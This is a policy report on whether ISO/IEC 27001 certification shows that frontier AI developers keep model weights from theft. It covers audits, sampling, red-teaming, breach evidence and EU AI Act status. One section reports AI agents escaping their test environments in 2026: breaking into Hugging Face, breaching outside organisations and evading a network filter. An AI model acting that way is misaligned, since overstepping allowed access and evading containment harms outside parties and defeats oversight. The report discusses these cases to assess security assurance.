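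## What certification auditors check, and what they do not

Certification auditors see far more than the public does. They read the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, talk to staff and look at some of the machines. Their job is to find out whether the developer runs its security as it planned to, which they can do without attacking anything. The audit therefore need not show that a capable attacker could not copy the weights, so it still matters a lot that the developer chose its own scope, risks and controls.

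### From document review to recertification

Two standards govern certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to audits of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds rules for information security, so that certification bodies work in a "competent, consistent and impartial manner" (ISO, 2024). The current edition of ISO/IEC 27006-1 came out in March 2024. Accredited bodies must follow it in every audit that begins after 31 March 2026, according to a client notice from TÜV NORD CERT, a German certification body.

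ISO sells that edition, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27006 (2007)* (2010), an Indian edition identical to the international text of 2007, is free. The current edition still has clauses on the same main steps, as the list of clause titles in UKAS's *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) shows. (UKAS is the UK's accreditation body.)

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the ISMS documents, judge whether the organisation is ready and plan the rest of the audit. ISOQAR, another certification body, says in its guide *The ISO/IEC 27001 audit process explained* that stage 1 takes no more than two days on site for most small and medium businesses.

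In stage 2, the auditors check that the organisation follows its own policies and procedures and that its ISMS meets every requirement of ISO/IEC 27001. They also check whether the risk assessment, the Statement of Applicability and the controls in use match. For example, if a developer's Statement lists a cap on data leaving the weight servers as "in place", the auditors can ask to see it.

A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, and the auditors must support each one with evidence. The developer must correct any nonconformity found at a later audit by a deadline that the certification body sets according to how severe the problem is. Under the 2007 edition, if the developer misses that deadline, the certification body must suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to certify.

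The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for a shorter surveillance audit in each of the first two years after certification. They review internal audits, management reviews, earlier nonconformities, changes to the system and a selection of other requirements. A recertification audit before the certificate expires starts the next cycle. Certification bodies also need special arrangements for clients that make major changes between visits. A new training cluster might well count as a major change if it is in scope.

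A frontier developer may not want to show outsiders how it guards its weights. The 2007 edition lets a client declare that some records are too sensitive for the auditors to see. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the ISMS adequately without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. A developer could therefore in principle hold a valid certificate even if its auditors never read its most sensitive documents about weight security. The 2024 edition still has a clause on access to records.

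### Who may audit, and who checks the auditors

The 2007 edition of ISO/IEC 27006 required each auditor to have at least four years of practical work in information technology, including two in information security. Auditors also needed five days of training and experience of at least four certification audits, totalling 20 days. The 2024 edition sets none of these minimums. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), issued by an international association of accreditation bodies, lists the four-year minimum among the deleted requirements.

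Deleting the requirement for four years' experience did not necessarily lower the standard for auditors. The annex on auditors' knowledge and skills, which was guidance in the 2015 edition, became binding in 2024. Four years of running office networks would also not have qualified anyone to judge an AI company's defences. But an outsider can check years of experience more easily than knowledge, and certification bodies now have more room to set their own criteria.

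Accreditation adds a second layer of checking. An accreditation body such as UKAS assesses whether certification bodies follow the two standards, and teams of peers from other countries evaluate the accreditation bodies. IAF says the aim is to make certificates from accredited bodies acceptable worldwide. UKAS warned that it would suspend any certification body that had not adopted the 2024 edition by the deadline, and withdraw its accreditation if the problem lasted more than six months.

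The assessment for that change of edition could be fairly light. IAF required accreditation bodies to spend at least one day on each certification body, on top of normal oversight. They could spend this time reviewing documents and did not have to watch an audit. An accreditation body checks whether a certification body audits competently but does not repeat the audit of the developer, so a regulator should not count accreditation as a second assessment of whether the weights are protected.

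### Auditor-days for a developer of 1,000 people

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to work out how much time it needs to audit each client completely and effectively, according to an accreditation document from SECO, Switzerland's economic affairs office. For information security audits, the calculation starts from the number of people working within the scope. Schellman says one reason is that auditors have more people to interview at a larger organisation.

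The 2007 edition's chart of average audit times gives 18.5 auditor-days for stages 1 and 2 together for 876 to 1,175 people. An auditor-day is one auditor's full working day. The figure probably still applies under the 2024 edition. An example for that edition in *Question 48.5* (2024), from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, gives 13 days for 150 people and 10 days for 50, and both match the 2007 chart.

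The 2007 edition also sets yearly surveillance at about a third of the initial audit time and recertification at about two thirds. A developer with 1,000 people in scope would therefore get roughly the following audit time.

| Audit | Timing | Auditor-days |
|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 | Before certification | 18.5 |
| First surveillance audit | Year 1 | 6 |
| Second surveillance audit | Year 2 | 6 |
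| Recertification | Year 3 | 12 |

The 18.5 days include planning, reading documents and writing the report. Auditors should normally spend at least 70% of that time, about 13 days, on site. Suppose they spend five of those days on clauses 4 to 10, which cover matters such as risk assessment, internal audits and management reviews. That leaves eight days, or 64 hours, for the controls. If the developer has selected 90 of the 93 controls in Annex A, the auditors have about 43 minutes for each.

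Auditors would divide their time unevenly. They might spend a whole day on access to the weights and five minutes on whether staff lock their screens. But if a dozen controls bear closely on the theft of weights, an even split of audit time gives those controls about eight and a half hours in total. In that time the auditors must also consider how the same controls protect customer records, source code and payroll.

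Certification bodies adjust the starting figure up for complicated organisations and down for simple ones. The 2007 edition gives examples of what makes an ISMS highly complex, including 1,000 staff or 100 servers. A frontier developer clearly belongs in the top category, but so does a regional hospital with 100 servers. The starting figure in the chart depends on the number of people, not on what a thief could do with the data. A developer with 150 people in scope would start from 13 days however dangerous its model was.

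A large number of people doing the same job can shorten the audit. Under the 2024 edition, a certification body may count them as the square root of their number, according to European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*. If 225 of the developer's 1,000 people answered customers' questions, they could count as 15. The total would fall to 790, for which the old chart gives 17.5 days, one day less than for 1,000. Narrowing the scope has a larger effect, since a product scope with 300 people would start from 15 days.

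### Samples

Auditors cannot look at every account, contract and server in 13 days, so they take samples. The 2007 guidance suggests choosing some employees and checking that somebody authorised all their access rights. Certification bodies may also sample sites if one central management runs them under the same ISMS, but they must visit every site with significant risks before certification. Those sites should include a data centre that holds frontier weights, but the client sets the criteria for which risks are significant.

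Sampling is a sensible way to learn whether a procedure generally works, but it is much less likely to find a rare exception, and a thief needs only one. Suppose 1,000 accounts can log in to the research network, and ten of them can read the weight file although they shouldn't. An auditor who picks 25 accounts at random has about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The rules let the auditor choose the method, and a good auditor would instead ask for a list of every account that can read the file, which is quick if the developer can produce it.

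### What counts as evidence

According to the 2007 edition, auditors get the best evidence from their own observation, such as seeing that a door is locked. They can also examine records that a control produces, such as signed approvals for access rights. They can interview staff and check whether the answers are true. They can also test a control directly by trying to do something it prohibits.

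That last kind comes closest to an attack. An auditor might ask an engineer without permission to try opening the weight file, and check that the system blocks the attempt. This would catch a control that nobody had switched on, but it would not show whether the engineer could get in by stealing a colleague's login or exploiting a flaw in the file server.

In the 2007 edition of the guidance, "system testing" means reviewing systems directly, such as by looking at their settings. The guidance recommends it for managing encryption keys, restricting access to information and removing the access rights of people who leave. For information leakage, separating networks and isolating sensitive systems, it calls system testing "possible", meaning that auditors can do it but usually don't need to. These are some of the controls that matter most for keeping weights from leaving a building. A 2024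 revision updated the guidance to fit the new Annex A, and certification bodies still don't have to follow it.

Auditors must judge whether controls work. Under the 2007 edition, they determine whether controls are "implemented and effective to achieve the stated objectives", but the organisation sets those objectives. If a developer's objective is to detect large data transfers within a day, an alert that arrives after six hours counts as effective, even if a thief with a fast connection could finish long before then. An auditor who thinks the objective is too weak can challenge the underlying risk assessment, because the organisation must show that its threat analysis is relevant and adequate. However, the standard sets no minimum for how strong the threats in that analysis must be.

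### Hiring someone to attack

In a red-team exercise, the developer hires experts to attack its real systems. They might agree with a few senior managers on a goal, such as copying a dummy file as large as the real weights out of the checkpoint store. The rest of the staff don't know about the exercise. The red team can send deceptive emails, look for software flaws and try to walk into the building. Afterwards, it reports which routes worked and whether anyone noticed.

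RAND's attacker classes give a sense of how long this could take. An OC2 attacker is one professional working for several weeks. Four weeks would be 20 working days, slightly more than the whole initial audit of a 1,000-person developer. An OC3 group is ten professionals working for several months. Three months would be about 630 working days in total, or 34 times the audit. OC4 is 100 people working for a year, which is well over a thousand times the audit.

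A red team can work in less time than the attackers it imitates, because the developer can give it a staff login or a diagram of the network that a real attacker might need months to get. Five specialists working for eight weeks would still spend 200 person-days, almost 11 times as long as the auditors, and they would spend all of it testing whether somebody can reach the weights.

Red-teaming has its own weaknesses. If one team fails, another might still succeed. A red team has to obey the law, so it cannot tap a telephone company's cables or threaten an administrator's family, as a foreign intelligence service might. The developer also chooses and pays the red team, and could limit the exercise to its best-defended systems.

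Appendix 4.5 of the Code of Practice lists red-teaming, independent external security reviews, bug bounties and tests of personnel integrity among the ways a provider can gain assurance about its security. The table compares these methods with an ISO/IEC 27001 audit.

| Method | What happens | What it can reveal about weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 audit | Auditors read records, interview staff, observe controls and review some settings | Whether the developer runs the controls it chose | Auditors don't have to try to defeat the controls |
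| External security review | Specialists examine how the developer designed and set up its systems | Weaknesses in the defences, including ones nobody has exploited | The specialists may see only some systems |
| Red-teaming | Hired experts attack the real systems | Whether a particular route to the weights works, and how soon staff notice | Failure doesn't rule out other routes |
| Bug bounty | The developer pays outsiders who report flaws | Flaws in systems that outsiders can reach | Internal systems and dishonest staff are usually out of reach |
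| Personnel integrity test | A tester offers staff a bribe or asks them to break a rule | Whether they refuse and report it | It covers few people and may damage trust |

The difference is clearest in checks on insiders. The 2007 guidance suggests that auditors check staff screening by sampling some personnel files. Those files may show that the developer ran a background check on an engineer three years ago, while a personnel integrity test shows how that engineer responds to an offer of money today.

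A developer can combine the two approaches by listing yearly red-teaming as a necessary control in its Statement of Applicability. The 2007 edition requires clients to give auditors access to reports of independent security reviews, and it advises auditors only to read those reports when checking the control on such reviews. The auditors could then confirm that the red team did its work and that the developer fixed what it found, but they would still be relying on the red team's skill.

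### SOC 2 Type 2 reports

Many AI companies also offer their customers SOC 2 reports, which an accounting firm issues after reviewing a company's security practices and controls. In a Type 1 report, the firm gives its opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether the controls operated over a period, usually several months.

A Type 2 report gives more detail than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate because it describes the controls, the auditor's tests and the results. It might show, for example, that the auditor checked 25 people who had left the company and found two who could still log in a week later. Another company could have the same problem, correct it and receive an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that does not mention it.

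The test period also makes it harder to pass by preparing only for the auditors' visit. A developer could remove unnecessary access rights the week before, but the auditors would still see the earlier excess access in six months of records. Surveillance audits put similar pressure on certified companies, but only once a year.

A SOC 2 report has some of the same limits as the certificate as evidence about weights. The company describes the system it wants the audit firm to examine and designs its own controls to meet general criteria. If one control is that a manager reviews access to the weights every quarter, the firm can check that every review took place, but the control could operate as designed even if 500 people had permission to copy the weights.

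### Who pays the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its certification body. A certification body that denies a client certification may lose several years of fees, and one with a reputation for difficult audits may struggle to attract new clients. The customers and members of the public who rely on the certificate have no say in the choice.

Several rules address this conflict. Outside auditors must not have helped design, run or maintain the client's ISMS in a way that compromises their impartiality. The people who decide on certification are not the ones who carried out the audit, and the 2007 edition requires them to record their reasons if they overturn an auditor's negative recommendation. Binding rules on audit time make it harder to win clients by offering very short audits. A certification body that breaks the rules could also lose its accreditation, which would cost it far more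 than one client's fees.

These protections are much more effective against audits that break the rules than against audits that follow them but spend only a few hours on the controls that protect the weights. An accreditation body would have no reason to object to an audit of the second kind, because it meets the standard.

In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of helping customers avoid proper audits. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software for passing audits such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company promised to get customers through certification in days instead of weeks or months, and one of its founders claimed in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

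IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the whistleblower's allegations that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. The original post, by DeepDelver in *Delve*, describes forms that Delve had filled in and customers needed only to save. It also accuses the company of drafting the auditors' assessments and tests. If the allegations are true, some of these customers would have had no independent check of their security.

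Nobody has proved these allegations. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, has denied them, calling them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The commentator Oliver had not verified them when writing *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, but thought them specific enough to take seriously. Even if true, they concern one company and the audit firms it worked with, and would not show that a frontier developer's certificate came from a sham audit.

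The case still suggests that a regulator that receives a certificate could ask how many auditor-days the audit took, who did the work and which accreditation body oversees the auditors. Software can collect documents quickly, but auditors must still do their own work. Under the 2007 chart, even an organisation of ten people or fewer needs about five auditor-days, and one of 50 people needs ten. A developer also has its own reason to want good answers to these questions because, according to IANS, companies that relied on a flawed certification may face liability and regulatory trouble.

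### What an audit does better than an attack

Auditors check that the developer records incidents, reviews its own controls and corrects its mistakes, and they come back every year to check again. They look directly at why nobody had found a flaw earlier and whether the developer will find the next one. A red team might find a flaw in a file server, which the developer repairs the next day, but it may learn little about either question.

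Audits also cover more areas than red-team exercises. A red team that gets in through a phishing email may never look at suppliers, building security or how the company removes access when somebody leaves. An audit has to cover all of these if the developer has selected the controls. A developer with a good ISMS and no red team would probably be safer than one that hires an excellent red team every year and ignores its reports.

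But this supports the audit only as a way to make security more reliable. A developer can reliably run defences that stop criminals but would not stop a state.

### Whether auditors know the machines

What auditors notice depends on their technical knowledge. The 2007 edition requires the audit team to have technical knowledge of the activities in scope, and requires the certification body to analyse the skills it needs before accepting a client. The certification body may add technical experts, who advise the auditors but cannot replace them. The team can be a single person if that person has all the necessary skills. If a frontier developer's cluster of AI chips is in scope, somebody on the team should therefore know how such a cluster works.

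Confidential computing is one example of why an auditor's technical knowledge matters. An auditor with general experience could confirm from a server's settings that the feature is on. An auditor who understood the technology would also ask who approves the code that runs in the protected area and what that code can output, because the weights could leave the area even if the settings look right.

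The thousands of chips in a training cluster exchange data at very high speed, so a traffic limit that works at the edge of the cluster could make training impossible inside it. An auditor used to office networks might accept a diagram showing a firewall around the cluster without asking which research tools can send data through it.

Some certification bodies may employ people who would ask these questions, or hire them for a particular audit. The certificate doesn't show whether the body that issued it did so. A regulator would need the auditors' names and relevant experience, and a list of the machines they examined.

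## How certified organisations have fared against attackers

If certified organisations suffered far fewer thefts than similar ones without a certificate, a regulator could give the certificate some weight without knowing how thoroughly the auditors had checked. Very few researchers have made that comparison, although the first edition of ISO/IEC 27001 came out in 2005.

### What researchers have measured

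*The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard* (Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 96 articles, books and book chapters published up to November 2020. Only 26% of the studies mentioned any outcome of certification, and about half of those had data. Seven credited certification with better risk prevention, but they relied on case studies, expert opinion or reasoning. Of the three studies that focused on the effects of certification, two measured share prices and the third argued from theory, so none counted breaches at certified and uncertified companies.

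*Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) reports that most empirical research on the standard has looked at why companies adopt it and what gets in their way. The paper also summarises a few studies of how investors react when a company announces its certificate, including the two from the earlier review. These studies typically compare the share price around the announcement with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. Tejay and Shoraka found no significant effect among 32 US companies. Hsu and colleagues found no benefit for 25 European and US firms compared with uncertified firms in the same sectors. Deane and colleagues found a positive reaction to 111 announcements, whereas Malliouris and Simpson, in *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), found a significant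 negative one in an international sample.

These results would be weak evidence about security even if they agreed. A share price can rise because investors expect the certificate to attract customers, or fall because it costs a lot to get, and neither movement is much evidence of whether an attacker can get in. Podrecca and colleagues' finding that certification went with higher profitability and labour productivity at 143 US-listed firms has the same problem.

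The closest evidence on whether breaches cost certified companies less is a 2025 study by Garg and colleagues. They compared US-listed firms that had suffered breaches with firms that had not, to see whether certification reduced the risk of a share price crash. According to Özmen and colleagues, certification did not entirely prevent crashes but might improve how the market reacts to a breach. Share price losses are the wrong measure for model weights, because shareholders could recover while people outside the company were still exposed to whoever had the stolen model.

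A few studies come closer to measuring security itself. A 2023 study by Øyvind Toftegaard, listed by the Norwegian university NTNU, covers certification and the technical security of Norway's electricity grid operators. Other researchers have described its results as mixed. Mirtsch et al. (2021) asked 125 certified German companies about their motives and the effects they had experienced, but had no uncertified companies for comparison. A student thesis by Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches and identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the main areas for prevention. Its sample can suggest what went wrong, but it leaves out organisations, certified or not, that were not breached.

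Companies that sell certification sometimes make much stronger claims. The title of PECB's white paper, *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*, suggests that certification kept companies off the list of largest breaches. It may have, but chance could produce the same result. Suppose the list had 20 companies, and 5% of all companies large enough to appear on it were certified. Even if certification had no effect, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 20 were certified.

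### Why a simple comparison could mislead

A researcher who did count breaches would still have to account for why some companies seek certification and others don't. A well-run company may get certified because it already takes security seriously, and it would have had fewer breaches even without the certificate. But Culot and colleagues report that certification is more common in industries with a history of attacks, which would make certified companies look less secure. Some companies also build an ISMS to the standard without paying for an audit. Because they would count as uncertified, the comparison would understate any benefit of the standard itself.

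In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used an official survey of Israeli businesses to study security controls, not certificates. In the raw data, companies with more controls had more incidents. This doesn't show that controls attract hackers, because many companies had presumably bought them after an attack or because they were already attractive targets.

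To avoid this problem, the researchers looked for something that made companies adopt more controls but did not result from a recent attack. They chose a security directive that the Israeli government had issued in 2017, at least two years before the incidents in the survey. Their sample was the 993 companies that knew about the directive.

| | Implemented the directive fully | Implemented it partly or not at all |
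|---|---|---|
| Companies | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of controls, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Had to handle an attack in the past 12 months | 42% | 49% |

The first group had 1.1 more controls on average and an incident rate 7 percentage points lower, a rough effect of 6 points per control. The full analysis also accounts for size, industry and other features that attract attackers. For large, high-revenue companies that used cloud services, it estimates that going from 13 controls to 18 cut the chance of an incident from 81% to 58%, or nearly 5 points per control. Among the riskiest companies, adopting six basic measures, such as two-factor authentication and regular software updates, cut it from 80% to 42%.

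This is fairly good evidence that ordinary controls work, and a company preparing for an ISO/IEC 27001 audit would probably adopt many of them. But the method assumes that implementing the directive affected incidents only through the number of controls. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of a vigilant company, and such a company may also install updates sooner or train its staff better, which could account for some of the measured effect. The survey also counted both successful attacks and attempts that a security team had to handle, and only about a tenth of the companies with incidents reported harm.

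Under-reporting also makes it hard to compare certified and uncertified companies. According to *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), industry sources suggest that the true number of breaches is between 3 and 30 times the reported number. A certified company has procedures for detecting and recording incidents, so it might report a larger share of them. Suppose 1,000 certified companies suffer 60 breaches and report one in three, while 1,000 uncertified companies suffer 100 and report one in ten. The public record would then show 20 breaches in the certified group and 10 in the uncertified group. Certification would appear to double the risk, even though the certified companies had suffered 40% fewer breaches.

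These studies provide little evidence about attacks by states. The Israeli survey covered businesses with more than ten employees, most of which would never interest a foreign intelligence service. If states are behind only a tiny share of incidents, a control can greatly reduce the total without having any effect on state attacks.

### Breaches at certified companies in South Korea

South Korea's national certification scheme, ISMS-P, is modelled on ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion ISO/IEC 27002, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reported in December 2025 that 27 of the 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered data breaches, and that no company had ever lost its certificate. Without a breach rate for similar uncertified companies, we can't tell whether 10% is high or low. The individual cases are more informative because they show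 what each certificate covered.

KT, a telecommunications company, had a certificate that covered some of its IT services but not its telecommunications network, which is where hackers got in. South Korea's data protection regulator, PIPC (2026), found that the hackers had copied login credentials from KT's femtocells, small base stations that improve reception in customers' homes. KT had set these devices to remain valid for ten years and did not restrict the internet addresses from which they could connect. The hackers had access for almost a year, and the personal information of 16,647 subscribers leaked. The regulator recommended that KT extend its certificate to the telecommunications network.

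Scope doesn't explain every case. The retailer Coupang had a certificate for all "Coupang services" when a breach affected 33.7 million of its customers.

KT's case also shows why breach counts are unreliable. The company learned in March 2024 that malware had infected some of its servers, and did not report it. A year later, during an investigation of another company's breach, it deleted logs from ten of those servers. Because the relevant network logs were missing, PIPC could not establish what had happened to the personal data on 38 infected servers. If nobody had investigated, a researcher counting breaches would have missed the infections.

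After these and other breaches, the Korean government decided to add penetration tests and live demonstrations to its audits. Shin & Kim say the reform is meant to address the gap between compliance on paper and actual security.

### Two intrusions at Microsoft

The best-documented failure at a company with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates happened at Microsoft. As in the KT hack, the attackers relied on credentials that stayed valid for far too long. Groups linked to two states got into Microsoft's systems within a year. The case is particularly useful because Microsoft spends heavily on security and also hosts other developers' models.

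In May and June 2023, a group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024. The group had obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers use to create proof that somebody has logged in. Anyone who holds such a key can forge that proof without the person's password.

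Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it in 2021. Its staff replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when they stopped after the process contributed to a large outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw in its software allowed a consumer key to be used to access business and government accounts as well. The US State Department noticed the intrusion in detailed logs, for which it paid extra, and told Microsoft. The Board could not establish how the group had obtained the key. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

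Microsoft disclosed the second intrusion in January 2024 and attributed it to a group linked to Russian intelligence. The attackers had begun in November 2023 by trying common passwords on many accounts. One password worked on an old test account that did not require a second login step. From there, they took over an old test application that had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems and used it to read the email of senior executives and security staff. In March 2024, Microsoft said the group had since used information from those emails to reach some of the company's source code and internal systems.

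Microsoft listed Exchange Online, the email service in the first case, among the services covered by its ISO/IEC 27001 certification, but it is less clear whether the certified ISMS also covered the consumer login system that the key belonged to. For the second case, Microsoft's published scopes mostly list services that customers buy and don't mention old test accounts used by its own staff. The table gives a judgement on whether an ordinary audit would have found each failure.

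| What failed | Did a certificate cover it? | Would an audit have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| A signing key from 2016 was still valid | Unclear | Possibly, if auditors had asked when staff last replaced the key |
| Software accepted consumer keys for business accounts | Probably, as part of the email service | Unlikely without a code review or a test attack |
| Microsoft did not notice the forged logins | Probably | Unlikely, because the logins looked valid |
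| A test account had no second login step | Unclear | Only by luck in a small sample, but easily from a complete list of accounts |
| A test application had access to corporate email | Unclear | Unlikely, unless auditors traced its permissions |

The old key is the failure that fell most clearly within the scope of an audit, because Annex A covers key management. An auditor who asked for the record of the last key replacement would have learned that staff had stopped replacing these keys. But Microsoft has a huge number of keys, and the auditor would have had to choose this kind to check. Even perfect key management would not have prevented the software flaw.

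Schellman's 2024 certificate for Microsoft Azure took effect in May, about a month after the Board published its criticism. The Board and Schellman assessed different things. The standard requires a working process for finding and correcting weaknesses, and a company can have one soon after an investigation has shown how serious its weaknesses were. A customer who saw only the certificate would not have known about the investigation.

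One company's experience can show that certification isn't enough to stop attackers of this kind, but not that it has no effect. If Microsoft's certified controls had stopped nine out of ten state operations, the public would mostly have heard about the tenth. The Russian-linked group got in by guessing a password. A second login step, which is an ordinary control, would probably have prevented this if it had been applied everywhere, but a sufficiently determined state would presumably have tried another way in.

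The comparison with model weights is also imperfect. A signing key is small enough to write on a piece of paper, so limiting outgoing data would not stop its theft. Weights take up terabytes, so a developer that strictly limits outgoing data has much more time to notice somebody copying them. On the other hand, Microsoft could revoke the stolen key once it knew about the theft, which a developer cannot do with stolen weights.

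### The public record of weight theft

RAND's 2024 study counted two known leaks of leading models' weights. Both happened after the developer had chosen to give outsiders a copy, and neither began with a break-in. Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted a copy online within days. Mistral's chief executive blamed the other leak on an employee of a customer that had early access to the model. Better protection of the developers' own servers would not have prevented either leak, though stricter rules on sharing might have.

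Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker broke into a frontier developer and stole weights it was trying to keep secret. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a few years without a confirmed theft could be luck. If ten certified developers each faced an independent 5% chance of such a theft every year, there would be a 21% chance that none of them lost any weights in three years. At 10% a year, the chance would be about 4%. A clean three-year record would therefore be decent evidence against an annual risk of 10% or more, but only weak evidence against 5%.

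That calculation also depends on somebody noticing each theft and telling the public. Microsoft learned of the first intrusion from a customer, but a developer whose weights are stolen may have no customer who could detect the theft. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to use it secretly.

People have stolen other AI secrets. In her talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* (2025), Lisa Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Google has ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, but their published scopes mainly cover infrastructure and products for customers, so they may not have included the systems that held those documents.

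The past record may also be a poor guide because attackers' tools are improving. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that state-associated groups are using AI tools in cyber operations. Frontier models also become more worth stealing as they become more capable.

### Agents that left their test environments

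In 2026, developers' own AI agents escaped environments meant to contain them. OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test in July. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had evaded a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

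These were failures of containment rather than thefts of weights. A developer usually runs an agent's tools and stores the model's weights on separate servers, so an agent that escapes its tool environment doesn't automatically reach the weights. But the developers were relying on isolated networks and filters on outgoing traffic, and they would rely on similar measures to keep weights from leaving. A skilled intruder would probably have little difficulty with an environment that an agent can leave by accident.

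Public information does not show whether any ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covered those environments. OpenAI's published scope lists only products, and Anthropic's public page gives no scope. If the test systems were outside the certified ISMS, the incidents are little evidence of how well certified controls work. If they were inside, the auditors either did not examine the isolation or examined it and accepted it. A regulator would draw a different conclusion about the certificate in each case, so it would be worth asking the two companies which one applies.

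### Estimates of developers' current security

In May 2025, Thiergart gave one of the few public estimates of how secure frontier developers are on RAND's scale. She co-leads a task force of around 40 people from across the industry working out how US developers could reach SL5. She thought most developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few of the most advanced might have been starting on parts of SL4, and some were at a much lower level. She said that this was her own estimate and that none of it was publicly stated.

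The estimate is more than a year old, and developers may have improved since. She works to raise security levels, which might incline her to see the current ones as inadequate, but also gives her more contact with these companies than most outsiders have. She did not say which companies were at which level, so nobody can use her figures to compare certified and uncertified developers.

If she was about right, a typical frontier developer in 2025 could stop a capable lone professional attacker but was still working on defences against criminal gangs and dishonest staff. Several such developers had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate by then. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which RAND's SL3 would rule out.

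## How a regulator could rely on the certificate, and what it would have to add

Too little is publicly known about breaches and thefts for a regulator to judge how far it can trust a certificate, and EU law gives ISO/IEC 27001 no special status as evidence that a developer protects its weights. But authorities in other fields, such as energy and health care, have made the certificate more useful by making some of the decisions that the standard leaves to the company. The AI Office could try the same for weights.

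### The certificate's legal weight today

Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act, a provider can show that it meets its duties by following an approved code of practice, complying with a European harmonised standard, or convincing the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Only compliance with a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

An international standard can become a harmonised one only after the Commission requests it from a European standards body, however many companies already use it. The Act's article on standards, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, also requires a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 27001 as a European standard, but the Commission has not cited it for the duties in Article 55.

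A citation might not help a provider much anyway, because the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the duty. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation chooses and manages its protection, while Article 55 requires an adequate level of protection. A provider could therefore be presumed to manage security properly and still have to prove that its defences are strong enough.

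A more suitable standard is probably years away. The European Commission's request for AI standards covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps select job applicants, not general-purpose models. Even that work ran late, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. After publication, the Commission still has to review whether it can cite the standards, according to its *General FAQ*.

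MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code of Practice first. This order is reasonable, since a standard written now could lock in measures that engineers will soon replace. But it means that for now a certificate is only one piece of evidence. A signatory can cite it under the Code, and a provider that hasn't signed can offer it as part of its alternative means of compliance.

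### What a signatory can do with the certificate

Signatories may rely on international standards only as far as these cover the Code's provisions, so a provider would have to check each security measure separately. A certificate with a suitable scope, together with the Statement of Applicability, is decent evidence for software updates, rules on removable media, background checks and incident handling. It is poor evidence for the registry of weight copies, the review of interfaces that can read weights, and confidential computing, because a developer can conform to ISO/IEC 27001 without any of them.

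The provider makes its case in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must include the Security Goal, all the mitigations and the reasons for any departure from Appendix 4. Alignment with international standards is only one part of explaining how the mitigations meet the goal, so a provider that reported only that it holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would cover a small part of one of these points.

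Measure 7.4 also requires the provider to include any available reports from independent external security reviews. Whether a certification audit counts as one is debatable. The auditors are independent, but under Appendix 4.5 such reviews are meant to validate that security mitigations are effective, whereas certification auditors mostly check whether the developer runs the controls it chose. A provider could reasonably submit the audit report as a supplement. It would be more informative than the certificate, since it should at least show what the auditors looked at and which nonconformities they found.

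If no independent evaluator tested what a model can do, Measure 7.4 requires the provider to justify that, but it contains no matching rule for security reviews. Appendix 4.5 calls for those reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a provider with a large security team will tend to think its expertise adequate. It could then go without a review and not have to explain why, which is a gap the AI Office may want to watch.

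The AI Office is in a better position than a customer because it can see the whole Model Report. Under the European Commission's Code, providers may redact the report only where national security law requires them to. However, a provider may finish training a model months before selling it, and somebody could steal the weights during those months, before the AI Office receives the report describing how the provider protects them.

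### The Commission's questions since August 2026

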